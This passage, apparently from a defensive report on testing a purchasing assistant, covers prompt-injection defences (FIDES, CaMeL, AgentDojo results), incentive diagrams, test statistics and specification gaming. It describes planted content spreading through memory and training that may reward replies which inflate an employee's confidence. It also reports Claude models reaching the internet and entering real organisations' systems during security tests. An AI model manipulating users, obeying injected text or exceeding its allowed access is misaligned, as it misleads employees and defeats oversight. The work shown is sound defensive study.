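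A similar problem arises when a tester removes parts of the input to find out what an answer was based on. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on prompts that contained the same content twice. Removal scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, because the model could use the second copy when the first was gone. The paper's own method, which scored at least 99, measures attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. It learns from labelled examples which attention reflects actual use of that text. Without such a method, a tester checking whether a recommendation depends on an oak price has to remove that price from both the email and the attached price list.

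### Waiting, and starting a new session

A system's memory can affect later sessions, so a test that ends when the reply appears cannot detect those effects. The tester should close the session and ask a related question from another employee's account, then ask again a week later. The tester should also ask the same questions of a copy of the system with its memory erased and compare the answers.

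The later question should be about a different kind of purchase, because models in the memory experiments applied notes to tasks that the original request did not cover. For example, if an employee says that a box of screws doesn't need a second quote, the tester might later ask about a $60,000 saw.

The tester can trigger the nightly script and the monthly export by moving the clock forward on a test copy of the system. This shows whether a marker reaches the export file, but not what a model would learn from that file. To find that out, the developer could train two small models that differ only in whether their data includes the assistant's replies, though the results may not fully carry over to a larger model.

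Kasneci and Kasneci recommend measuring how often planted content spreads from one session to another, and testing whether safeguards still hold after 50 or more turns of a hostile conversation.

### Labels that travel with the data

These tests examine samples of a system's behaviour. Information-flow control instead tracks data while the system runs. Software labels each piece of data to show whether its source is trusted and who may read it, then checks the labels before deciding whether to allow an action.

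Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of this kind for AI agents, Microsoft's FIDES. When the system combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a price list, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the budget, the permitted readers of a recommendation based on both are

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

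Anything based partly on untrusted data counts as untrusted. A single email from a stranger could therefore make a whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text under a variable name and showing the main model only the name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer a question about it. If its answer can only be yes or no, the stranger can influence the main model by at most one bit.

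Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With label checks on, none did, whether the agent was ordinary or used FIDES. The advantage of FIDES was that it usually completed more tasks under those checks:

| Tasks completed, with no attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
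|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss is unavoidable under these rules, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the checks are meant to stop. The rest depends on how well the model handles variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

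Google's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A second model extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it.

Reports differ on how much this reduces usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that it completed 18 of 48 with policy checks on. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL needs a description of each tool's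 output format to be reasonably useful, because it writes its program before it has seen any output.

The choice of policy also affects how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared the FIDES policy with one based on where each piece of data came from. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under FIDES and 62.5% under the other policy, while attacks succeeded 0.6% and 0.9% of the time, respectively.

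The overhead of these defences varies just as widely. For agents that operate a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a design based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the text processing of an unprotected agent. One based on FIDES added 29.6 times, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step. *SPIDES* (2026), a system for agents that use a web browser, cost $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

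Labels also spread further than necessary, since most systems assume that a reply used everything in the prompt. In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues found that 12% to 14% of the inputs in public projects did not affect the output. When they tuned their method to miss about 1% of the real influences, it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones, depending on the model. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that dividing the work among several agents, so that fewer handle untrusted text, also limits the spread, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

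For an advisory model, the default settings matter more than any of these drawbacks. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential unless a developer decides otherwise, so FIDES checks labels just before tool calls. The purchasing assistant makes no tool calls, so FIDES would never check anything it writes. To change that, the company would have to treat the ticket rule, the spreadsheet script, the memory store and the export as actions. It should also interpret the zero in the AgentDojo results carefully, because Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only altered the text of a reply, which may be the whole harm to an employee who relies on the assistant's prices.

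### What the training rewards

After finding a route, the next step is to check whether training gives the model an incentive to use it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams. These show the system's decision, the score it is set up to maximise and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The system can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the score. The paper's example is a content recommender much like the one Krueger and colleagues considered, in which a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks.

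Suppose the developer trains the purchasing assistant on employees' ratings. Two of the paths are:

- answer → employee's confidence → rating
- answer → ticket → email to supplier

The first path affects the score used in training, so training may reward answers that sound confident. The second path doesn't affect the score, so there is no reason to expect training to favour replies that open tickets, although a reply that happens to contain "order now" still opens one.

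Now suppose the developer trains only on conversations that led to a purchase. If suppliers who receive the email often follow up and make a sale, the answer has a new path to the score through the ticket. Training may then favour replies that contain "order now", even though nobody has changed the ticket rule.

The formal definition uses a thought experiment in which the answer stays the same but the employee's confidence is set to what a different answer would have produced. If the expected rating falls from 4.2 to 3.8, then 0.4 points of the rating come from the answer's effect on confidence. Everitt and colleagues say that an incentive exists if every best strategy produces such a difference in some situation.

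*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates how removing an arrow can remove the incentive. If a purchasing expert who never meets the employee rated the answers, the employee's confidence would no longer affect the score. The expert might still prefer answers that sound sure, so the developer would need to draw that path too. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and a model may never learn to act on it.

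### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the tester runs 300 trials and finds no harmful effect. If such an effect occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the limit is about 3/300, or 1%, so the tester can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. If the assistant gives 2,000 replies a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 20 harmful effects a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials.

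The trials also have to be independent. If the tester writes 300 requests by filling different product names into ten templates, requests from the same template may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 requests count as only ten trials, and the limit is about 26%. Incomplete logs also raise the limit. If the logs record only half of the harmful effects, 300 trials with none recorded give a limit of about 2%.

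Even a large test can miss a rare trigger. Suppose the assistant misreads prices in Swiss francs, which appear in one of every 200 requests. A test of 300 randomly chosen requests has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of including none. Testers can fix this by deliberately including foreign currencies, but only if they think to. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time, so a low average error rate gives little protection.

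Trials have to last long enough to detect slow effects. Three hundred clean one-hour trials provide no evidence about the monthly export. Running 300 month-long trials one at a time would take 25 years.

### What the list leaves out

All of this testing depends on a description of the system, and that description may be wrong. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an example from electronics. An automated search was set up to find a circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal. It tried out connections between ten transistors on a real circuit board and kept the arrangements that scored best. Some circuits scored well without producing the signal. They picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, using the board's metal tracks as an aerial.

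Nobody had listed radio waves as an input. The search produced a radio because it kept whatever raised the score, and the score rewarded a strong signal even if it was noise. Other circuits in these experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, or stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation includes only what its designers consider relevant, so a simulated version of the experiment could not have found the radio waves. A test copy of the purchasing system has the same limitation if it leaves out, say, the add-ons in employees' browsers.

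Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security exercises and entered real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The purchasing assistant has no tools, unlike these models, but its testers could also be wrong about what a test copy can reach.

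The first search for such cases had a similar weakness. Anthropic reported in September that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed internet access was possible. The search missed a set of transcripts in which access was also possible, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

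Monitoring may not catch what the list leaves out, since outside testing in 2026 also found gaps in the monitoring of untrusted AI models.

A tester can check a boundary by trying to reach a harmless outside address from inside the test copy. The tester can also record all network traffic leaving the system, instead of watching only the consumers in the table. For example, if an employee's browser add-on sends every reply to a translation service, encryption may hide the marker, but the service's address will still appear in the record.
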